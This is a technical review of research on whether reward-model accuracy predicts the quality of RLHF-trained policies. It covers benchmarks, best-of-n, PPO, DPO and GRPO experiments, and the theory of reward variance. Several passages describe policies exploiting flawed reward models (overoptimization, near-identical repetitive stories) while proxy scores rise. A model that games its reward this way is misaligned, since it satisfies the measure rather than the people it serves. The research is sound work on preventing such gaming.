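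Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. Wen and colleagues suggest that the accuracies in the first group were too similar to distinguish the models. A developer choosing between two late candidates will often find their accuracies too similar as well.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different mistakes

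Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's only fault were independent random noise, the case that Gao and colleagues considered. For normally distributed quality and noise, Wen and colleagues derive the link between accuracy and the share of a rise in the score that reflects better quality. They solved their equations numerically, but the result simplifies to

real share of the rise = sin²[180° × (accuracy − ½)]

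| Accuracy on randomly drawn pairs | Share of a rise in the score that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Under this model, raising the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 80% nearly doubles the value of each point of reward. Noise of this kind can't make the policy worse.

The experiments didn't fit this pattern. With one gold model, gold scores hardly fell as best-of-n sampling chose from more answers, but with another they fell noticeably for almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Some of the mistakes in the second case must have been systematic, so that stronger selection favoured a particular kind of bad answer. If two reward models are each wrong on 25% of pairs, a policy can exploit one that overrates every long answer far more easily than one that makes scattered mistakes.

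### Which test pairs predict better

Wen and colleagues also looked for test sets that would predict results better. They tried testing the reward model on answers from the policy about to be trained. In PPO, this gave a slightly higher rank correlation than the original RewardBench answers (0.65 compared with 0.61), but in best-of-n sampling it gave a lower one (0.64 compared with 0.75). Answers from three other language models did about as well. But all ten reward models had started from the same checkpoint as the policy, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a reward model that was unfamiliar with the policy's style.

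The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The researchers ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most useful pairs for best-of-n sampling compared a middling answer with a poor one, while the most useful pairs for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model spends much of the run judging good answers. A test set full of obviously bad answers is therefore relevant only early in the run.

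The choice of prompts also affected the results. In best-of-n sampling, the gain on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other subjects. In PPO, accuracy in a subject did not reliably predict improvement in that subject, possibly because training on one kind of prompt changes answers to the others.

Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons constant, the extra answers had no clear benefit for PPO. Calibration was a very poor predictor of results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO. Doubling every score, for example, would change a reward model's calibration, but best-of-n sampling would still choose the same answers.

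### The case for moderate accuracy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, concluded that moderately accurate reward models give better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of the T5 language model to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved these reward models at many points in training, from two steps to several thousand, and ran PPO against them. On all three tasks and at all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

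They attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible for a reward model trained for thousands of steps on only 3,853 questions. But their measurements can't establish the paradox, because the models used to evaluate the policies were hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training.

| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the model that judged the policies |
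|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

When a top reward model and the judge disagreed about an answer, either could have been right. The best policy was also more likely to come from a reward model of intermediate accuracy, since there were many of these and only one model could be the most accurate. If 20 reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would have only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the best policy.

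The experiment was also narrow. The largest T5 policy had under a billion parameters, the reward models all used one small architecture, and all three tasks came from a single dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their result justifies testing earlier checkpoints of a reward model, but not making one less accurate on purpose. They also found that the best reward models gave more variable rewards on two of the three tasks, and in theory reward variance matters in a way that accuracy doesn't capture.

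### A plateau in policy quality

In other experiments, making the reward model more accurate eventually stopped helping but did no harm. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from Llama 2 7B, using up to 10,000 example answers from Stack Exchange for the policies and up to 100,000 preference pairs for the reward models. They ran PPO on every combination and had GPT-4 grade the results from 1 to 10. Better reward models and better starting policies both improved the results at first, but beyond a certain quality neither brought any further gain. Malik and colleagues' PPO results show a similar plateau for reward models from the same model family as the policy.

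The plateau that Lu and colleagues found may be partly due to short training runs. Each run had 200 steps with a batch size of 32, or about 6,400 scored answers, whereas Llama 2's PPO runs used at least 100,000. A slightly inaccurate reward model might be good enough for a short run but fail in a longer one, so extra accuracy could still help a developer who optimizes harder.

To find the cause, the researchers tested how well the reward model judged the policies' own answers. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts from two policies of different quality and asked people with computer science expertise which answer to each prompt was better. Their best reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 40% of the pairs. When they repeated the analysis with larger versions of Llama 2, the agreement rate barely changed, from 60.5% at 7 billion parameters to 60.4% at 70 billion.

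This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the 7-billion-parameter reward model was right on only about 66% of ordinary test pairs, assuming that two column labels in the paper are swapped, as their scales suggest. Its accuracy therefore fell by about six points on the policies' own answers. Some of that drop could have come from pairs that were harder to judge, as happened in Anthropic's and Meta's later batches.

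Removing the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed led to better policies, even though PPO had fewer prompts to train on. To avoid needing human labels for every prompt, Lu and colleagues developed an automatic score for each one. In its most effective version, GPT-4 writes 30 deliberately worse answers to a question that has a known good answer. The score combines two quantities:

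- how far the reward model scores a worse answer above the good one, if it does
- how likely the policy is to write that worse answer

The score gives little weight to a serious reward model mistake if the policy would never write the answer. Removing the fifth of prompts with the worst scores improved the policies, while removing a random fifth had no significant effect. Adversarial attacks on the reward model found mistakes just as easily, but in text so unnatural that the policy was very unlikely to produce it. Filtering prompts by those mistakes helped least. These results support Nvidia's later decision in Nemotron-Cascade to restrict RLHF to prompts that its reward model could judge.

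### Benchmarks checked against people's votes

Language models judged the policies in all the experiments above. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, instead used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to every prompt with one from a randomly chosen rank, then trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to the site cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting policies and three unmodified Llama models.

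The table gives the ratings, with each difference converted into an expected win rate against the starting model.

| Reward model used for training | Arena rating | Expected win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 1216 | 55% |
| Athene, 8B | 1209 | 54% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 | 54% |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 1200 | 53% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 1189 | 52% |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | – |
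| Skywork, 8B | 1176 | 50% |
| Skywork, 27B | 1173 | 49% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 | 49% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 1172 | 49% |

Four of the nine reward models, including by far the largest, produced no detectable improvement. All nine had scored well on the original RewardBench, but within this group higher scores were associated with worse policies. A benchmark that can distinguish good reward models from bad ones may still misrank the best ones.

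Frick and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and compared its measures with the ratings. Accuracy on 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models correctly overall had almost no correlation with the ratings. A reward model can get that ranking right despite many mistakes on individual prompts because the mistakes cancel out in the average, whereas DPO learns from the individual pairs.

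The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used a score from near the bottom of each reward model's range across categories such as maths, coding and hard prompts, instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area.

These results support Meta's confidence in accuracy, provided that the test pairs are well chosen. But with nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best of many measures. The test comparisons and the final votes also came from the same website, so a reward model that had learned the tastes of that site's users would do well on both. A developer with different users should collect test comparisons from them. Frick and colleagues also note that DPO on a fixed set of answers gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model than PPO does.

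*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made the pairs harder. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair, so the reward model couldn't rely on differences between a strong writer and a weak one. The researchers also varied length and formatting, so that the wrong answer sometimes looked more impressive. Across four policies that another team had trained with PPO, RM-Bench results had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on maths, coding and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four reward models, even the higher correlation was not statistically significant.

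*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can choose answers that suit a particular user. It predicted policy quality better than two earlier benchmarks, but the rank correlation was still only 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO. The study used six reward models, and a random ranking of six models would show a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. This is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that the benchmark lets developers skip full policy training.

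### Judges that reason before answering

Generative reward models such as Nvidia's can reason before giving a verdict, which often makes them more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, tests whether this reasoning also makes them better for training a policy.

The task was creative writing, where no program can check an answer. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This model, the gold evaluator, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 22,000 other pairs, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained verdict-only judges to name the better story, using supervised fine-tuning. They trained reasoning judges with GRPO, rewarding them for reaching the correct verdict.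 The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

The researchers then trained policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy generated two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers discarded any pair for which the two results cancelled out and used the rest for the DPO update. Every ten steps, they saved a set of stories. They used the gold evaluator's comparisons between these sets to compute an Elo rating for each stage of training.

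Verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the verdict-only judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
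| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the gold evaluator's comparisons but not variation between training runs. The policies trained with verdict-only judges also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for the others.

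Higher accuracy did not always mean a better policy, even among checkpoints of one judge. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose during training from 59.7% to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better policy. This is better evidence for stopping a reward model's training early than Chen and colleagues had, because the gold evaluator supplied the judges' training labels and so defined the right answer. But it is only one comparison, and 79.2% is high rather than moderate accuracy in this setting.

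Large differences in accuracy still mattered. The untrained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was correct about 60% of the time, and its policy peaked at 542 Elo. The fully trained judge's policy peaked at 803 Elo but then overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own judge rose by 163 points while its gold rating fell by 301. It was still ahead of the untrained judge's policy at step 450 but had fallen behind by step 460.

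### What could explain the reversal

The DPO update suggests how a more accurate judge could be worse for training. Let Δ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one since the start of training. If the judge gets the pair the wrong way round, the gradient of the loss changes by

β∇Δ

where β is DPO's regularization strength and ∇Δ is the gradient of Δ with respect to the policy's weights. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but ∇Δ can be large for one pair and small for another, and mistakes that push the weights in the same direction add up. A judge with fewer mistakes can therefore do more damage. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and did not measure these gradients.

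Reasoning itself may not explain the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold evaluator, like the winning judges, was a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning. If such models share preferences that appear on unfamiliar stories, the gold evaluator would favour policies trained with its own kind of judge.

A small check with another judge leaves that possibility open. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the best stories from both kinds of run in two settings and chose those from the verdict-only runs in 42 of 80 cases. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges, it chose them in 17 of 40 cases (42.5%), although the gold ratings had implied about 69%. No people judged the stories.

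Some of the highly rated stories were also clearly defective as a group. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy had the same opening line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time can't detect repetition across the whole set.

The finding about judge size depends less on the contrast between the two recipes. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the average of the run's five best ratings from 1467 to 1630, a gap equivalent to winning about 72% of comparisons. The policy therefore benefited from a judge more than three times its size, which agrees with Nvidia's results for single-score reward models. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

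These results don't show that Nvidia was wrong to choose reasoning judges, because Nvidia uses much larger judges on a wider range of tasks, and the experiment didn't train the policy with PPO or GRPO. Ye and Benton's short-story results also favoured a judge trained on written critiques. But the accuracy figures that developers publish for reasoning judges aren't enough to show whether that choice was right.

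### Tests to run before a long training run

A developer can learn more from a few inexpensive tests than from a more precise score on a public benchmark. In one such test, people compare answers from the current policy, and the developer measures the reward model's accuracy on those comparisons. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this test won't always rank similar reward models better than a general test set does. It is still useful for deciding whether a refresh is due and for detecting a reward model that doesn't suit the policy, though their study design couldn't test the second use.

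Comparing an old and a new reward model this way requires human labels only for the pairs on which they disagree. When both choose the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a label can't change the difference between their accuracies. Suppose the models disagree on 300 of 2,000 pairs and people side with the new one on 180 of them. The new model is then right on 60 more pairs than the old one, a lead of 3 percentage points. Labelling all 2,000 pairs would give the same difference.

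Meta's results showed that pairs with a clear difference in quality need a separate accuracy figure, and the later studies suggest how to choose these pairs. For PPO, the worse answer should be mediocre, not terrible. In some pairs, it should be the longer or better formatted of the two, so that a reward model can't score well by rewarding style. Reporting accuracy separately for each subject will reveal a weak area that an average would hide.

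Best-of-n sampling tests the reward model under mild optimization without any training. The developer draws 32 answers to each prompt and picks the answer the reward model scores highest among the first 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The developer then has the picked answers graded by people or an exact check. Quality should rise with the number of answers. If it levels off early, the reward model can't distinguish between good answers. A fall in quality means the reward model is already overrating some bad ones. Frick and colleagues saw such declines for many reward models on a coding benchmark.

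A reward model can pass this test and still work poorly in PPO, because choosing the best of 32 answers corresponds to a KL distance of only about 2.5 from the initial policy, and PPO usually goes much further. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the Llama-based reward models performed best in best-of-n sampling but were among the worst in PPO.

The remaining candidates need short trial runs with the real training algorithm and a policy from the intended family. Nvidia chose the size of its Nemotron-Cascade reward model this way, using a 7-billion-parameter policy. But a trial can be too short. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in the creative-writing experiment, the earliest peak came at about step 130, so a 100-step trial would have missed every decline. Comparing several checkpoints saved throughout the trial shows how good each reward model's policy gets and how long the reward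 model remains useful.

People, or at least a judge from another model family, should compare the resulting answers. The differences may be small. The best policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment would beat its starting model only 55% of the time, and with 400 comparisons, that result would be only two standard errors from a tie. Someone should also read a few dozen answers from each policy side by side, because pairwise comparisons alone would not have revealed that 94% of the stories began with the same line.

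## Theory of why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are, especially for answers the policy often writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still improve a policy arbitrarily slowly. This may be one reason accuracy predicted policy quality so loosely in earlier studies.

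### Three answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. It stores one number for each, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes each logit in proportion to

p(r − mean)

where p is the answer's probability, r is its score, and the mean is the policy's average score. The table gives this push for two invented reward models, A and B.

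| Answer | True quality | Probability | Score from A | Push from A | Score from B | Push from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.50 | −0.0053 | 0 | −0.0891 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 9% | 0.51 | +0.0004 | 1.0 | +0.0811 |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 1.00 | +0.0049 | 0.9 | +0.0080 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B reverses answers 2 and 3. But A scores the common bad answer only 0.006 below the average, so training with A barely discourages it. B pushes that answer's logit down 17 times as hard, and also pushes the best answer up harder than A does.

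If each training step changes the logits by the current pushes, B brings answer 1 below 50% in 8 steps, while A takes about 115. But B's mistake later causes its policy to settle on answer 2, so the probability of answer 3 never exceeds about 2% and true quality levels off near 0.6. A's policy overtakes B's in true quality after about 120 steps and then comes to favour answer 3. B is therefore better for a run of 50 steps, and A for a run of 200.

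### What the theorem says

The reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean, weighted by how often the policy writes each answer. It is about 0.0025 for A and 0.088 for B. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a given amount is at least

C / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is measured for the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The bound applies to gains in both true quality and the reward model's score. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the minimum time ten times as long, regardless of the reward model's accuracy.

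The gradient is the average of (r − mean)∇log π(answer) over the policy's answers. If nearly all of them score close to the mean, nearly every term is close to zero. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small when the variance is low.

The theorem covers any language model that chooses tokens through a softmax. It assumes bounded scores, very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers. It also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance in the scores doesn't guarantee fast progress.

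A second theorem compares reward models directly, but only for policies with a separate logit for every answer, as in the example. For almost any two levels of accuracy, there is a reward model at the first level that teaches arbitrarily slowly and one at the second that teaches much faster. The slow model's scores all fall within a narrow band, while the fast model gives one good answer a high score and every other answer a score near zero. The theorem shows that accuracy doesn't rule out slow teaching, not that accurate reward models usually teach slowly.

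Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Low variance in the scores could therefore help explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did well in best-of-n sampling but poorly in PPO.

### The same reward model with a different policy

Reward variance depends on the policy's probabilities, so the same reward model can improve one policy quickly and another slowly. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models that each reward a different good answer. Each quickly improves a policy that already gives the rewarded answer fairly often, but is arbitrarily slow to improve a policy of the same overall quality that almost never gives it.

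Which reward model is better to train with can also change during training. After about 30 steps with B, the example policy gives the three answers probabilities of roughly 2.5%, 97% and 0.5%. B now lowers the best answer's logit by 0.0004, while A would raise it by 0.0024. A is now the better choice even though B's variance is still 20 times as high, because variance affects the speed of learning and not its direction.

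As a policy narrows, more of its answers get similar scores, so it learns more slowly from the reward model even if the model still ranks those answers correctly. Ackermann and colleagues describe a different problem, covariate shift, in which the reward model fits the policy's new answers poorly. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers can help with both problems.

A refresh can't always restore the variance, though, and it shouldn't if the policy's answers really are equally good. If the policy has almost stopped varying its answers, no reward model can give their scores much variance. For example, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and one answer has 97% of the probability, the variance can't exceed 0.029, compared with a maximum of 0.25 when two answers are equally likely.

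### Experiments with language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on gold-labelled pairs, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the starting policy. A sixth reward model kept the gold model's ranking but shrank its scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, so the policy learned almost nothing from those prompts. The researchers put all the reward models on a common overall scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, the shrunken version and the gold model.

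| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers for every prompt | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| For half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| For none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the policy's own answers doubled the variance and improved accuracy on those answers, which supports using them in a refresh.

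The experiments used RLOO, a version of REINFORCE, to train the policy. The shrunken gold model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the learned reward models worked better than the gold model itself. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and sometimes fell. The perfectly accurate model also kept the policy closer to its starting point for the same gain in quality.

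Across the six trained or modified reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward and 0.83 with the increase in true quality. In repeats with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data or another gold model, the correlation with true quality fell to between 0.26 and 0.41, while the correlation with training reward stayed between 0.66 and 0.94. Variance therefore predicts how fast the training reward will rise much better than how fast the answers will improve. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted true quality better than variance alone in all these settings, though six reward models are too few for precise estimates.

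The researchers also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table gives the average increase in the gold score over three runs.

| Reward model | Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma, 2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama, 3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| Tulu 2, 8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma, 2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

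The Tulu reward model was the best for one Llama policy and the worst for the other. RM-Gemma had the highest variance with every policy but the lowest accuracy on the policies' answers. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, RM-Gemma's score rose by 0.58, but the gold score rose by only 0.09. GRM-Llama's score rose by only 0.29 with the same policy, but the gold score rose by 0.17. High variance can make things worse when the reward model is wrong, because the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes quickly.

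### Multiplying or standardizing the scores

Multiplying A's scores by 6 would raise their variance 36-fold, to about B's level. But the KL penalty would stay the same size, so this would shift the balance between reward and penalty just as dividing the penalty's coefficient by 6 would.

Multiplying A's scores also wouldn't give the policy any new information. Almost all of A's variance comes from answer 3, which appears in only about 8% of groups of eight sampled answers. In the other groups, A's scores differ by at most 0.01, and multiplying them would multiply any error in that difference too. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling the rewards did not change their main results.

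GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). If a group contains answer 1 seven times and answer 2 once, A and B therefore produce the same policy update, even though A's scores for the two answers differ by 0.01 and B's by 1.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, standardization keeps only which answer scored higher. Razin and colleagues repeated their test of public reward models using GRPO, apparently with two answers per prompt. If so, reward variance could not have had its usual effect. The reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and all four reward models were nearly tied for the fine-tuned Llama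 policy.

In larger groups, how much the rewards differ can still affect the size of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. The update is about a third smaller when one of eight answers is right than when four are. Without standardization, the update is proportional to the variance, and the same change shrinks it by more than half. If all the answers get the same reward, there is no update in either case. In an experiment with a more reliable judge, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that 57% of groups were entirely right or entirely wrong, so the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy.

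Standardization also amplifies noise. If the answers in a group are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, GRPO scales that error up to the size of a real difference in another group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the gradient estimate. All else equal, the bound is 100 times as high for a prompt with a hundredth of the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity with a Bradley–Terry style reward.

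*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the spacing of the scores before GRPO standardizes them. The method maximizes the variance within fixed limits while preserving the mean and never reversing the order. Eight equally likely answers with scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1 would become four zeros and four ones. Pythia policies trained this way reached higher gold scores than with ordinary GRPO in the same number of steps. Since GRPO cancels any uniform scaling of the scores, the benefit must come from the new spacing. The method also erases differences between the best answers, which could matter more in longer runs.

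A developer can check how a new reward model will affect the current policy before training with it. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends sampling about 16 answers per prompt from the policy and scoring them with both the old and new models. If the new model adds most to the scores of longer answers, the policy will probably write longer answers than it would have under the old one. For GRPO, the developer should first divide each score by the standard deviation for its prompt. The paper also advises repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint, since the policy's answers will have changed.

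### Getting stuck on a mediocre answer

Even an accurate reward model with high variance can teach slowly. Changing B's scores to 0, 0.9 and 1.0 corrects its only mistake and leaves the variance at 0.075. The policy still moves to answer 2 first, because that answer starts out nine times as likely as answer 3. It then takes several thousand steps to switch to answer 3, far longer than with A. A avoids this delay because it scores the mediocre answer barely higher than the bad one.

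Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can therefore speed up learning. Mistakes about answers the policy almost never writes have little effect, as do most mistakes about answers that score below the policy's average. Their theory uses a single prompt and exact gradients, but they found a similar effect when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both.

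They also adjusted the accuracy measure so that it ignores a misranking if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted gains in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Training the reward model and policy as one problem

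The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy writes the answers for the next round of comparisons. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, express this dependence as two nested problems:

- Upper level: choose the reward model r that minimizes the average pairwise loss on answers written by the policy π_r.
- Lower level: π_r is the policy that maximizes the average score from r minus β times the KL distance from the SFT model.

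An ordinary refresh treats the new comparisons as fixed while it trains the reward model. In the two-level version, changing the reward model also changes which answers it will have to judge. Solving this directly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large language model. Ding and colleagues avoid them with a known solution of the lower-level problem, which also underlies DPO:

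r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in the pairwise loss. Substituting this formula turns the two problems into one that requires training only the policy. The gradient is then the usual DPO gradient plus a term that accounts for how changing the policy changes the pairs it generates.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, DPO had a win rate of 39.1% against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by a language model. The win rate rose to 47.2% when training also included some of the policy's own answers, labelled by a reward model, and to 50.4% when the labels came from the policy's own implied preferences instead. In tests with a smaller model, using the reward model added 189% to DPO's training time, and using the policy's implied preferences added 86%. The main baseline was DPO on fixed data, so the results don't separate the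 effect of the extra gradient term from that of the fresh answers.

More recent work extends the approach. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same reduction to ranked lists of answers, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) proposes an algorithm that solves the two-level problem without second derivatives.

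The upper-level objective measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices rather than how good the answers are. If a policy writes two equally good answers to each prompt, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.69. If it writes one good answer and one bad one whose true scores differ by 3, a perfect reward model's average loss is about 0.19. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the answers easier to tell apart, even if they get worse on average.
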